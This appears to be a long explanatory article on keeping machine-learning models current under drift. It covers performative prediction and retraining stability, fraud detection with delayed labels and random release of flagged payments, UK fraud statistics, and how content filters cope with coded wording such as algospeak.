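The full retraining schedule hardly mattered when Dasari updated a linear model after every labelled case. Accuracy on the artificial data was about 77% under every policy, including no full retraining. However, the labels arrived immediately. Dasari didn't test late labels, which would delay updates even when the model doesn't have to wait for the next retraining.

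### When the formulas fail

Both formulas describe change that accumulates smoothly. Suppose instead that nothing changes for 90 days and then the filter's error rate jumps by 0.09. The average is still 0.001 a day, but a 3.2-day schedule would retrain the filter about 28 times in each period, mostly when nothing has changed. The company should wait for the jump before retraining, then discard the older data once it has enough new labels. With v = 10, the statistical error from using only the new data stays above 0.09 until about 1,200 new labels have arrived, so keeping the old data may give better results until then. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) proposes making this choice with a test, combining old and new data unless the test detects a harmful shift between them.

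When patterns recur, a window that drops all data past a certain age can lose useful examples. Last December's payments may be a better guide to this December than October's, but a two-week window contains neither. The operator can keep a separate model for each season, or choose old examples by similarity, as Csaba and colleagues do. The case for retraining after an alarm is also stronger when patterns recur. When Dasari's artificial data switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, retraining at an error threshold reached 60% accuracy and retraining on a fixed schedule reached 56%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

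The calculation based on average age is less reliable when an opponent knows the retraining schedule. If thieves learn that a new filter goes live every Monday, they can save a new method for Monday afternoon and use it for the whole interval. If all of an interval's change comes at its start, the extra error is d · τ throughout instead of half that on average, and the best interval shrinks to √(C/(Kd)), or 2.2 days in the example. Retraining on irregular dates would remove this advantage. But d itself may depend on how often the company retrains. If thieves need only a few hours to get around each new version, the filter is equally weak on almost every day of any schedule, and retraining more often only adds cost.

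## Working out whether retraining will ever settle

The best window and retraining interval both depend on the rate of drift, which was an input to the calculations so far. When the deployed model causes the drift, each new version changes the data that the next one learns from. If the navigation app's maker retrains on data from the jammed side road, the new version predicts a long delay there, drivers stay away, and the next batch of data shows an empty road. Whether the predictions ever settle depends largely on how strongly drivers react to them.

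Economists studied a simple version of this problem in the 1950s. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, and Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts. Their answer was yes, provided the outcome doesn't jump as the forecast changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain this with a drawing. The drawing is a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A curve without jumps from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

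The drawing proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it. In more complicated settings, a correct forecast may not even exist. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### Stable models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the question into machine learning. Let θ be a model's adjustable settings and D(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once that model is in use. Training minimises the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Retraining therefore works like this:

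θ_{t+1} = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε · β / γ < 1

Here ε is the furthest the data can move when the settings change by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or settings change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how precisely the data determine the best settings. The whole expression limits how far the retrained model can move when the current one moves by one unit. If it equals 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model.

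If the expression is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as a feedback factor like this one approaches 1. It also finds that the same factor determines whether a model can give valid error ranges for its predictions.

The proof also assumes that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data, which is often false when decisions depend on a threshold, as they do in fraud filters. Suppose the app announces the chance that the side road will be clear, and every driver takes the road if the chance is at least 50%. After a forecast of 0%, the road stays clear, so the retrained model forecasts 100%, and everyone takes the road and jams it. The forecasts then alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with the same mathematics to show that a stable model may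 not exist.

### A stable model need not be the best

The best model in this setting has the lowest loss on the data it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that this model can differ from the stable one, and the same formulas fit a video site. Suppose the site shows two kinds of video equally often. If it predicted a 50% chance of a click for both, visitors would click on 70% of the popular kind and 30% of the other. The site displays a video more prominently when it predicts more clicks, so each 10 percentage points added to a prediction adds 2 percentage points to the click rate.

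The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the click rates that follow. The best predictions are 83% and 17%, although the click rates are then 77% and 23%. They are overconfident, but their average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the site has pushed visitors towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Retraining would undo it by returning the predictions to 75% and 25%.

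Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best model lie close together when the model's influence on the data is weak. An operator can also check much more easily whether a model is stable than whether it is the best. To check stability, the operator can collect data under the current model, train a new model on them, and see whether the new one does better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never give the operator a reason to replace it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to confirm a model is the best, the operator would need to know how every other model would do on the data it would produce. The operator has no such data for models it has never deployed.

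The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection, now known as the Lucas critique, to the models that governments used to choose economic policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, observed that forecasters kept refitting their equations and rarely used data from before 1947. When recent forecasts had all been too high, they lowered the equation's constant by the average error. Lucas thought this sensible, and the short-term forecasts were good. But the equations summarised decisions that people had made under existing policies, and he argued that some of the drift in the equations came from people adapting those decisions to new conditions. A new policy would change their decisions again, so good short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the policy's effects. Similarly, a bank's fraud filter may predict next week's fraud well under the present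 rules, but the bank may still be wrong about what thieves will do if it lowers the blocking threshold.

### Retraining under strong feedback

The condition that Perdomo and colleagues give covers only models with limited influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. He assumes that the expected outcome for each case is

a · s + b · f

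where f is the current prediction and b the strength of the feedback. The stable signal, s, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model, such as a video's quality, and a is its strength, which must be above zero. Feedback is positive when a prediction helps to bring itself about and negative when it works against itself. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, p times the squared prediction, which discourages large predictions. With unlimited data, each retraining gives:

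f_{t+1} = (a · s + b · f_t) / (1 + p)

The prediction that this rule leaves unchanged, called the fixed point, is a · s / (1 + p − b). Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b/(1 + p), so retraining converges from any starting point only if b lies between −(1 + p) and 1 + p.

The first row of this table could describe predicted minutes of watching a video, and the other rows predicted minutes of delay on a road:

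| b | a · s | p | First five predictions | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 12, 11, 10.5, 10.3, 10.1 | 10 |
| −0.8 | 18 | 0 | 12, 8.4, 11.3, 9.0, 10.8 | 10 |
| −1.5 | 25 | 0 | 12, 7, 14.5, 3.3, 20.1 | never |
| −1.5 | 25 | 1 | 12, 3.5, 9.9, 5.1, 8.7 | 7.1 |

With b = 0.5, the distance falls below 5% of its starting value after 5 rounds. With b = −0.8, the predictions swing above and below their final value and need 14 rounds. If each round had to wait six weeks for labels, the first case would take 30 weeks and the second 84. Slow feedback can therefore cause a long delay even when retraining is certain to settle.

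Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining eventually settles on quality, but with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, it takes 29 rounds to remove 95% of the initial error.

The penalty in the last row makes the predictions settle, but at the wrong level. The app predicts a delay of 7.1 minutes, and the actual delay is 14.3. The penalty preserves the ranking of cases if b is the same for all of them. A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale the model to a fixed size after each retraining, and Hardt proves that this works for positive feedback of any strength.

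If b differs between cases, even the ranking may be wrong. Suppose two videos have stable signals worth 10 and 8 minutes, and b is 0.2 for the first but 0.5 for the second because the site promotes it more heavily. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 12.5 and 16 minutes, so the weaker video ranks higher.

Hardt also shows how to find the stable prediction without waiting for retraining to converge. In the third row, the first change is −5 and the next is +7.5, so b = 7.5/(−5) = −1.5. The signal is then 7 + 1.5 · 12 = 25, and the stable prediction is 25/2.5 = 10. If the app announced a delay of 10 minutes, the delay would be 10 minutes. But with further retraining and no penalty, any small error would grow by half each round. The calculation assumes that the signal and feedback are constant. With limited data, noise in the two changes would also distort the ratio.

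The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of each round's training data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round. Progress is much slower if the developer adds each round's data to all the older data instead of replacing it. Halving the remaining distance then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the developer has already completed.

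### When the signal itself changes

Outside causes can change the signal or the strength of the feedback. Hardt proves that the starting model's influence still fades as long as b stays within the limits by a fixed margin. Two companies that began with different models but faced identical conditions would end up with nearly the same model. But if the signal or the feedback keeps changing, the models may have no single stable point to reach. If conditions repeat in a cycle, the model settles into a cycle too.

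When the signal moves steadily, retraining leaves a lasting error, much like the error floor under drift. If a · s rises by c each round and there is no penalty, every prediction ends up too low by c/(1 − b). For a rise of one minute per round, the error is 2 minutes when b = 0.5 but only 0.56 minutes when b = −0.8. Self-fulfilling predictions make it harder to keep up because the outdated prediction keeps the outcome lower.

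Hardt does not apply his result to opponents, but his definitions suggest that in fraud, the stable signal would be whatever thieves cannot change by reacting to the filter. A thief with a stolen card number still has to turn it into money or goods, so goods that are easy to resell should remain attractive under any filter. The feedback is probably negative. If the filter gives gift cards a high score, thieves stop buying them, the next labels make gift cards look safe, and the retrained filter lets fraudulent gift card purchases through again.

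Thieves who abandon gift cards may move to electronics. This is called displacement, when harmful activity moves to a less guarded place or method instead of stopping. Hardt's general version allows such links between cases. Suppose gift cards and electronics are equally common, and each point of predicted fraud on one moves 0.6 points of actual fraud to the other. If the thieves gave up instead, b would be −0.6 and retraining would settle. With displacement, fraud falls in one category and rises by the same amount in the other, so each round multiplies the deviation of the gap between the two scores from its stable value by −1.2, and retraining doesn't settle. A company that examined each category separately would wrongly conclude that its filter would settle. A penalty of 0.5 would change the factor to −0.8, which would let retraining settle.

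In content moderation, human reviewers judge what a post means, and a filter should have little influence on that judgement. A threat is still a threat after its author replaces a word with a code. The meaning of posts can therefore remain a stable signal while their wording changes, but a filter that relies on particular words may stop detecting it.

In trading, a company's future profits depend little on any one investor's forecast, but a pattern in its share price can disappear when investors trade on it. Suppose a pattern would yield a 2% gain if nobody used it, and each percentage point of forecast gain attracts enough buying to cut the actual gain by nine points. The only forecast that comes true is 0.2%, which may not even cover the cost of trading. A stable, correct prediction can therefore be worth little to an investor.

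If an opponent always reacts to the same model in the same way, that reaction is part of the feedback, and retraining can settle. Inventive opponents are a greater problem because they change the signal. A thief who copies ordinary shoppers well enough removes any difference the filter could detect, which amounts to a = 0. Retraining may still settle, but only on predictions that carry no information about fraud.

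Two further assumptions are doubtful when opponents learn. Hardt assumes that a model can change how common each kind of case is, but can't eliminate a kind or introduce a new one, such as a new method of attack. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but thieves who have learned a trick will still know it if the bank brings back last year's filter.

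### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a kind of stability is possible without assuming anything about how people respond. They study no-regret algorithms, which update a model as data arrive. The average loss of such an algorithm eventually comes close to that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. For suitable loss functions, retraining on all the data collected so far is a no-regret algorithm.

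The stable object is a mixture of models. After T rounds, the operator keeps all T versions and picks one at random each time it needs a model. Farina and Perdomo prove that no single model would do better on average on the data this mixture produces, apart from a gap that shrinks as T grows. The result covers threshold decisions, such as a school giving extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Using a mixture also removes the need to find a single stable model, which may not exist. Anagnostides and colleagues show that even when one exists, finding it under strong feedback is PPAD-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

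In the example of the road that is either clear or jammed, suppose the maker retrains on the whole history instead of the latest round. Starting from 0%, the forecast chance of a clear road goes to 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, and approaches 50%, which is also the best possible forecast. But the traffic does not settle. Drivers jam the road whenever the forecast is exactly 50% and avoid it whenever it is slightly lower, so the road is still jammed about half the time.

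A follow-up by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), looks for stable mixtures that need few deployments, which would help where each deployment means another wait for labels.

This kind of stability does not guarantee a low loss, and Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss. They also extend the result to people who react to the whole history of deployed models, as experienced thieves would. In that setting, the guarantee covers only the sequence of models the operator has already used, and compares it with one fixed model on the same data. If thieves change their method every month, any fixed filter would have done badly over the year, so the operator's filters can meet this standard while missing most of the fraud.

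## Keeping a fraud detector supplied with fresh evidence

Retraining can correct a fraud filter only if the company finds out which payments were fraudulent, and it learns this much sooner about some payments than about others. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. A card payment goes through five steps:

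1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the card's status. Online, a server does the equivalent within milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, refuse payments that are plainly fraudulent.
3. The company authorises everything else and adds facts about the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase.
4. Scoring rules and a trained model rate how risky the payment looks. A rule might give 0.95 to a card that someone used on another continent less than an hour earlier.
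5. Investigators take the riskiest payments, phone the cardholders, and record each payment as fraudulent or genuine. They block any card that a thief has used.

The investigators' labels arrive quickly, but they are few and cover only payments that already looked suspicious. For the rest, the company waits for cardholders to complain. If nobody complains within a set period, the company counts the payment as genuine, so fraud that the cardholder never notices enters the training data as a genuine purchase.

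Online shops face similar delays. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), from Microsoft and Virginia Tech, reports that a manual review takes minutes or hours. A chargeback, in which the bank demands the money after a cardholder complains, can take weeks or months. The system's own refusals are available at once, but they are the least reliable evidence because they record only the model's existing predictions.

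When a model blocks payments, some evidence about fraud never arrives. Stripe, which processes payments for online merchants, warns in its documentation that merchants cannot know which blocked payments would have been fraudulent.

Suppose a filter blocks 1,400 fraudulent and 600 genuine payments a day, and lets another 350 frauds through. If the company trains the next filter only on payments it allowed, each day's training data include only the 350 frauds that the old filter missed, out of 1,750. In a Stripe talk at PyData, a data-science conference, the speaker warned that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that Stripe had been blocking. If the company instead labels every blocked payment as fraud, it adds 600 false labels a day, and the new filter learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

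### Combining quick labels with complete ones

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described the problem of late labels in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015). In their later paper, they tested a remedy on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week.

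Their method trains one model on the last 15 days of investigators' labels and another on eight days of complete but older labels, then averages the two scores. It found more fraudulent cards among the 100 checked each day than a single model trained on both kinds of label. In the single model, the few recent labels had little influence because there were so many older ones. The model trained only on investigators' labels also beat the single model at picking cards to check, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments because it had seen few ordinary purchases.

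To measure the effect of the delay, the researchers also trained an idealised model that received the true label of every payment immediately. It did better on every measure than the model trained on week-old labels, as expected if each day of delay adds error under drift. They then joined payments from two non-consecutive months to create a sudden change. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% with the older labels alone and by 7.7% with the averaged models.

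The investigators' labels are a biased sample because investigators choose payments that look fraudulent. The usual correction, importance weighting, made things worse. It gives a case less influence the more likely it was to be sampled, so it reduced the influence of the cases the model most needed to learn from. When the researchers instead drew labels at random from payments above 500 euros, so that selection depended only on the amount, the same correction worked.

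Even when the researchers chose the best weighting for each day in hindsight, the results were only minimally better than with equal weights for the two models. Checking more than 100 cards a day provided more labels and improved detection. When the general delay rose from 7 days to 15, using 30 days of investigators' labels instead of 15 more than offset the effect of the longer delay.

A company could also ask investigators to check the payments that would improve the model most, which is called active learning. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because each such check takes time away from a payment more likely to be fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless added it to the two-model design, and Yelleti writes that this improved both models. Investigators' time is scarce everywhere, though, and Stripe has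 found that larger companies review a smaller share of their payments by hand.

### Feeding the model recent fraud rates

Mao and colleagues tried to keep a model current without constantly retraining it. Their system calculates recent fraud rates for each product, email domain, billing country and device type, updates them daily, and gives them to the model as inputs. It calculates each rate over the last four weeks and the last eight. If fraud on a product jumped from 1% to 5% two weeks ago, and all labels had arrived, the four-week rate would be 3% and the eight-week rate 2%. The model can use the gap between them to detect that an attack began recently.

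Another input, the weight of evidence, compares how common a feature is among frauds and among genuine payments:

weight of evidence = ln(share of frauds with the feature / share of genuine payments with it)

If gift cards make up 20% of frauds but 5% of genuine purchases, the log-likelihood ratio for a gift card purchase is ln 4, or about 1.4. If thieves switch to other goods and gift cards fall below 5% of frauds, the ratio becomes negative.

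These inputs still depend on labels. Recent fraud rates are too low because many chargebacks for the latest payments have not arrived yet, although in Mao and colleagues' data the recent rates rose and fell with the final ones. The categories also need to be the right size, because a fraud rate for a whole country hides fraud moving from one product to another, and a rate for a rarely sold item is based on too few sales to be reliable.

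The researchers tested the method on purchases from two of Microsoft's business partners. With false alarms held at 0.5% of genuine payments, adding the new inputs to the model raised the share of fraud caught by 2.2% at one partner and 12.3% at the other. With the share of fraud caught held constant, the inputs cut false alarms by about 20% and 31%, respectively. However, the researchers split the data randomly rather than by time. In a separate comparison on later payments, performance declined less with the new inputs, but the paper shows this only as a curve.

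### Releasing a few flagged payments at random

A company can learn about payments it would normally block by letting a small random share of them through and waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud models, Manapat recommended doing this both to test the current model and to train new ones.

In the example above, suppose the company releases 2% of the 2,000 payments it flags each day, or 40 payments. About 28 of them will be fraudulent, and if the average payment is £100, they will cost £2,800 a day. In return, the company gets 40 labels that represent everything it flags. When it trains a new model, it counts each released payment 50 times, so the 28 frauds and 12 genuine payments stand for the 1,400 frauds and 600 genuine payments it flagged.

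The labels also show whether the filter's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, has changed. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of labels it needs is:

n = [(1.645 · √(0.7 · 0.3) + 0.842 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 136

The value 1.645 comes from the accepted false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the desired chance of detection. The square roots measure how much individual labels vary. At 40 labels a day, the company collects 136 in about three and a half days. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% would take 534 labels, or more than 13 days.

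The label delay adds to this wait. If disputes take six weeks, the company learns of the ten-point fall after about 45 days. Releasing 4% of flagged payments would double the cost to £5,600 a day, and the company would learn of the fall less than two days sooner.

A bank can sometimes get labels sooner by blocking all the flagged payments, choosing 40 at random and phoning the customers, though this would take up a large part of a team that checks 100 cards a day. Phoning also fails when a thief has persuaded the customer to make the payment, because the customer will confirm it in good faith. A company that works for merchants may have no direct contact with cardholders, which makes random release more useful to it.

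The company can reduce the cost of releases by varying the release rate. Suppose half of the flagged payments are borderline, with 50% fraudulent, and the other half are almost certain, with 90% fraudulent. Releasing 3% of the borderline payments and 1% of the others still gives 40 labels a day but lets through only 24 frauds, which reduces the cost to £2,400. To estimate overall precision, the company then has to count each released borderline payment about 33 times and each of the others 100 times. The estimate is about as accurate as before. Manapat describes this as concentrating the "reversal budget" where it matters most.

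He also warns that payments by the same person are not independent. If released payments came in pairs that always had the same label, the company would need 272 payments instead of 136, which would take almost seven days to collect. A thief who retries a blocked payment 35 times has about an even chance of getting it through if the company makes a new random choice each time. The company could prevent this by choosing only once per card. Capping the amount of each released payment would also limit losses, but the company would then learn nothing about larger payments.

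### Pooling evidence

A thief may use one stolen card once at each of 50 shops. Each shop sees only one purchase, but a company that handles payments for all of them sees all 50. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that the company's model uses data from across its network of merchants, along with their fraud reports. Pooling this data gives a small shop evidence it could not collect alone. It also gives the shops a common weakness, because a trick that gets past the shared model can work at all of them.

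Banks share evidence through their trade body, UK Finance. According to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), in 2025 its intelligence unit sent about 2.8 million compromised card numbers back to the banks that issued them, so that the banks could act before thieves used the cards. Members also shared 929,000 intelligence records, to which UK Finance attributes savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. In a separate test with a large online platform, shared intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Some of this evidence stays useful for a long time, because thieves can use stolen card details for months or even years after a data breach.

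### Where fraud went after new controls

British banks reported 4.06 million cases of fraud in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, with losses of £1.28 billion, up 4%. They also stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, meaning payments the account holder didn't approve. UK Finance puts this at 70p of every £1 thieves tried to take. That figure must rest partly on the banks' judgement, since blocking a payment doesn't show whether it was fraudulent.

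The total does not show the large differences between methods. In this table, a redirected payment is one the victim meant for a real company or person but a criminal diverted, for example by impersonating the victim's solicitor. A payment to a dishonest recipient reaches the intended account, but the goods, investment or relationship is fake. The figures are losses in millions of pounds. UK Finance has no comparable data for the last two categories before 2020.

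| Method | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | 432.3 | 452.6 | 423.5 |
| Break-ins to online, mobile and telephone banking | 137.0 | 197.3 | 104.4 |
| Redirected payments | – | 220.3 | 139.3 |
| Payments to dishonest recipients | – | 200.5 | 437.2 |

Chips in payment cards are the clearest case of a fraud control that worked. UK Finance attributes the decline in counterfeit cards since 2008 to chips, which replaced the easily copied magnetic stripe. Criminals now typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not yet adopted chips.

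Passcodes had a more mixed effect. Banks began asking online shoppers to confirm purchases with a code sent to them, and thieves responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes, which they use to make a single purchase or to add the stolen card to a digital wallet. Cases of remote purchase fraud rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits the extra security with reducing the loss per case. Once thieves can obtain passcodes, a correct one gives a fraud filter weaker evidence that a purchase is honest.

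The shift from redirected payments to dishonest recipients is also consistent with the controls that banks introduced. One control compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It can catch a payment meant for a solicitor that has been diverted to another account, but it won't flag a fake investment firm whose account name matches what the victim typed. UK Finance adds that victims who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings, and that many such scams begin with small payments that don't look unusual.

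Still, the timing doesn't prove that the same criminals switched methods. UK Finance notes that investment scams are growing in countries from Canada to Malaysia, and Payment Expert (2026) reports that Visa also found criminals increasingly targeting individuals with scams. A trend that appears in countries with different controls probably has causes besides British bank checks. UK Finance blames adverts and posts on social media for the growth in investment scams.

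Between 2020 and 2025, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by £80 million, while losses from payments that customers were tricked into approving rose by £156 million. Card fraud also rose, by £21 million, so the figures don't show a simple switch from stealing cards to tricking customers. Unauthorised losses fell mainly in online banking, partly because customers moved to mobile apps. Relative to card spending, card fraud fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so banks have kept pace with card thieves even as the methods changed.

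The growth in scams also lengthens the label delay. A romance scam involves almost ten payments on average, and victims of romance and investment scams may take years to realise what has happened. UK Finance counts a fraud in the year the bank confirms it, so many of the cases it recorded in 2025 probably began earlier. The 40% annual increase in investment-scam losses may therefore reflect several years of growth.

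Even the national statistics change after publication. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported the 2024 figures as UK Finance first published them, with a 20% fall in cases where customers were tricked into paying. UK Finance's 2026 edition raises total losses for 2024 to £1.23 billion and shows a fall of less than 1% in those cases. UK Finance revises its data when it receives corrections or further information, but gives no reason for this change. A bank that judged its new controls by the first figures would have been far too optimistic about them.

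### What generative AI has changed

Generative AI makes it easier to write a convincing message, imitate a voice or produce a fake identity photo. UK Finance's statistics don't separate frauds that involved AI from those that didn't, so how much fraud this has added is unknown. Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* attributes the growth in fraud largely to criminals' use of AI, but those statistics don't measure AI's contribution.

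The claims about AI in UK Finance's publication come from a foreword by its partners BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology. The companies describe criminals using deepfakes to open accounts and AI to personalise scams. BioCatch recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but that figure covers all scams, not just those that used AI. Confirmed cases of customers being tricked into paying rose by only 7% across the industry. The difference could be due to better prevention or to BioCatch getting better at recognising attempts.

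Some types of fraud that AI might be expected to increase have fallen. FICO, which sells fraud detection, warns in *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* that AI makes synthetic identities more convincing, but it also reports that losses from card identity theft fell by 12% in 2025. Losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% to the lowest level on record, and UK Finance still considers software that recognises customers' voices effective against it. If cloned voices were defeating that software on a large scale, these losses should have risen. But fewer people now bank by telephone, and both types of fraud might have fallen further without AI.

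WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* describes a model that learned the structure of normal payments from tens of billions of transactions, much as a language model learns from text. It uses the methods behind generative AI for an older task, scoring payments. One kind of fraud it detects is card testing, in which thieves make thousands of small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe's head of applied machine learning credits the model with raising the detection of card testing on the company's largest users from 59% to 97%, with no increase in wrongly refused payments.

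That is a company's claim about its own product and covers one kind of attack. Card testing produces thousands of related payments in a short time, which gives a network-wide model plenty of data. A customer's first transfer to a fake investment firm provides much less, and the bank may not learn for years that it was fraud. To measure AI's effect on such scams, banks would have to record whether the criminal used AI, which victims often couldn't tell them.

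## Keeping a content filter current as users change their wording

A social media platform can often get a label for a post within minutes, because a reviewer only has to read it, whereas a bank may wait years to learn that a payment went to a fake investment firm. But the right label depends on the platform's policy as well as on what the post means, so a content filter can go out of date when users change how they write or when the platform changes what it forbids.

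### What each layer has to relearn

Large platforms usually check posts in several layers. The simplest is matching, which compares a post with a list of known items. The list contains banned words and phrases for text, and hashes for images and videos. Hashes are short fingerprints that let the platform recognise a copy without keeping the original. Matching takes little computation and is rarely wrong about exact copies, but it can't recognise anything that isn't on the list.

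A classifier learns from posts that reviewers have labelled, then scores each new post. It can catch a threat nobody has posted before if the wording resembles earlier threats. A newer approach gives a general language model the written policy and the post, and asks whether the post breaks the rules. These policies can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and 26,000 in Meta's.

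Human reviewers handle posts that software can't judge reliably. On Bluesky, software assigns the labels for sexual content, graphic content and self-harm, while human moderators assign those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Users can appeal when a platform removes their posts, and a reviewer then rechecks them. Appeals give the platform labeled examples of some wrongful removals, but not of the abuse it missed.

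| Layer | After new wording | After new images | After a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Add the new terms | Add the new hashes | Remove items the policy now allows |
| Classifier | Label examples and retrain | Label examples and retrain | Relabel old examples and retrain |
| Language model with a policy | Explain terms the model doesn't know | Explain symbols the model doesn't know | Edit the text and test again |
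| Human review and appeals | Teach reviewers the terms | Teach reviewers the symbols | Retrain reviewers and perhaps reopen old cases |

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) distinguishes changes in what people write from changes in what moderators consider abusive. The second kind occurs, for example, when a manager raises the threshold for rejecting comments. A platform knows when and how it changed its own policy, whereas a bank has to discover a thief's new method. But a policy change can make thousands of old labels wrong at once.

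Old labels can also become misleading when a word takes on a new meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the British word "gammon", which meant ham before it became a political insult. A classifier trained on posts from before the change would have learned that the word was harmless.

### From misspelled spam to coded vocabulary

Email providers faced this problem in the early 2000s. Early spam filters looked for giveaway words, such as the names of drugs, so spammers misspelled them. Later filters learned from labelled mail and weighed every word in a message. A misspelled drug name soon became better evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because honest senders almost never used the misspelling.

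Spammers padded their messages with ordinary words, and later put their text into images that word-based filters couldn't read. Providers learned to read the images, and also relied more on evidence other than wording, such as the sending computer's record and reports from other users. Spammers can misspell a word far more easily than they can build a good sending record, which takes time. Some researchers used game theory to design filters that account in advance for how spammers might respond.

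Social media users have developed a shared vocabulary of respellings, emoji and ordinary words with a second meaning. Much of this is known as algospeak, wording that people alter so that moderation software misses it but readers still understand it. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, collected 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky and sorted the disguises into 11 broad types. About 45% of the posts contained coded language, but this figure doesn't show how common it is on the platforms, because the researchers deliberately oversampled posts likely to contain it.

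Coded words are weaker evidence of abuse than misspelled drug names were of spam. Someone writing about a relative's suicide may avoid the word for fear that a filter will remove the post, and a sex educator may respell anatomical terms for the same reason. Firoozfar and colleagues write that users adopt coded language to "evade or contest" moderation. They sort it into 11 types by how people hide the meaning and deliberately leave out why people do so, so software that detects coded language still can't tell whether a post is abusive.

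If a platform treats every coded word as a violation, it will remove these innocent posts, and their authors will probably invent new codes. The filter's own mistakes would then be causing the change in wording. The platform can slow this by restoring wrongly removed posts and making clear which subjects it allows, though these steps would do little to discourage a spammer.

### Hiding from the filter without losing the readers

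People who want to spread abuse or falsehoods widely can't disguise their wording without limit, because their readers have to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this trade-off in a formula. Let d be the amount of disguise, U(d) the share of intended readers who understand the message, and D(d) the probability that the platform detects it. The evader chooses d to maximise:

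reach = U(d) · (1 − D(d))

Readers' understanding (U) and the filter's detection (D) both tend to fall as disguise (d) increases. A little disguise can increase a message's reach by lowering detection, but beyond some point, adding more loses more readers through confusion than it gains by evading the filter. Fillies and colleagues call the amount of disguise at which most readers stop understanding the message the Majority Understandable Modulation.

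In this invented example, mild disguise works best:

| Wording | Share who understand | Share undetected | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Mild disguise | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Heavy disguise | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Suppose the platform updates its filter and the undetected share of mildly disguised posts falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This cuts the reach of mild disguise from 0.45 to 0.18, so the evader switches to heavy disguise, which has a reach of 0.27. The evader's reach has fallen by 40%, but a platform that measured only mildly disguised posts would estimate a 60% cut.

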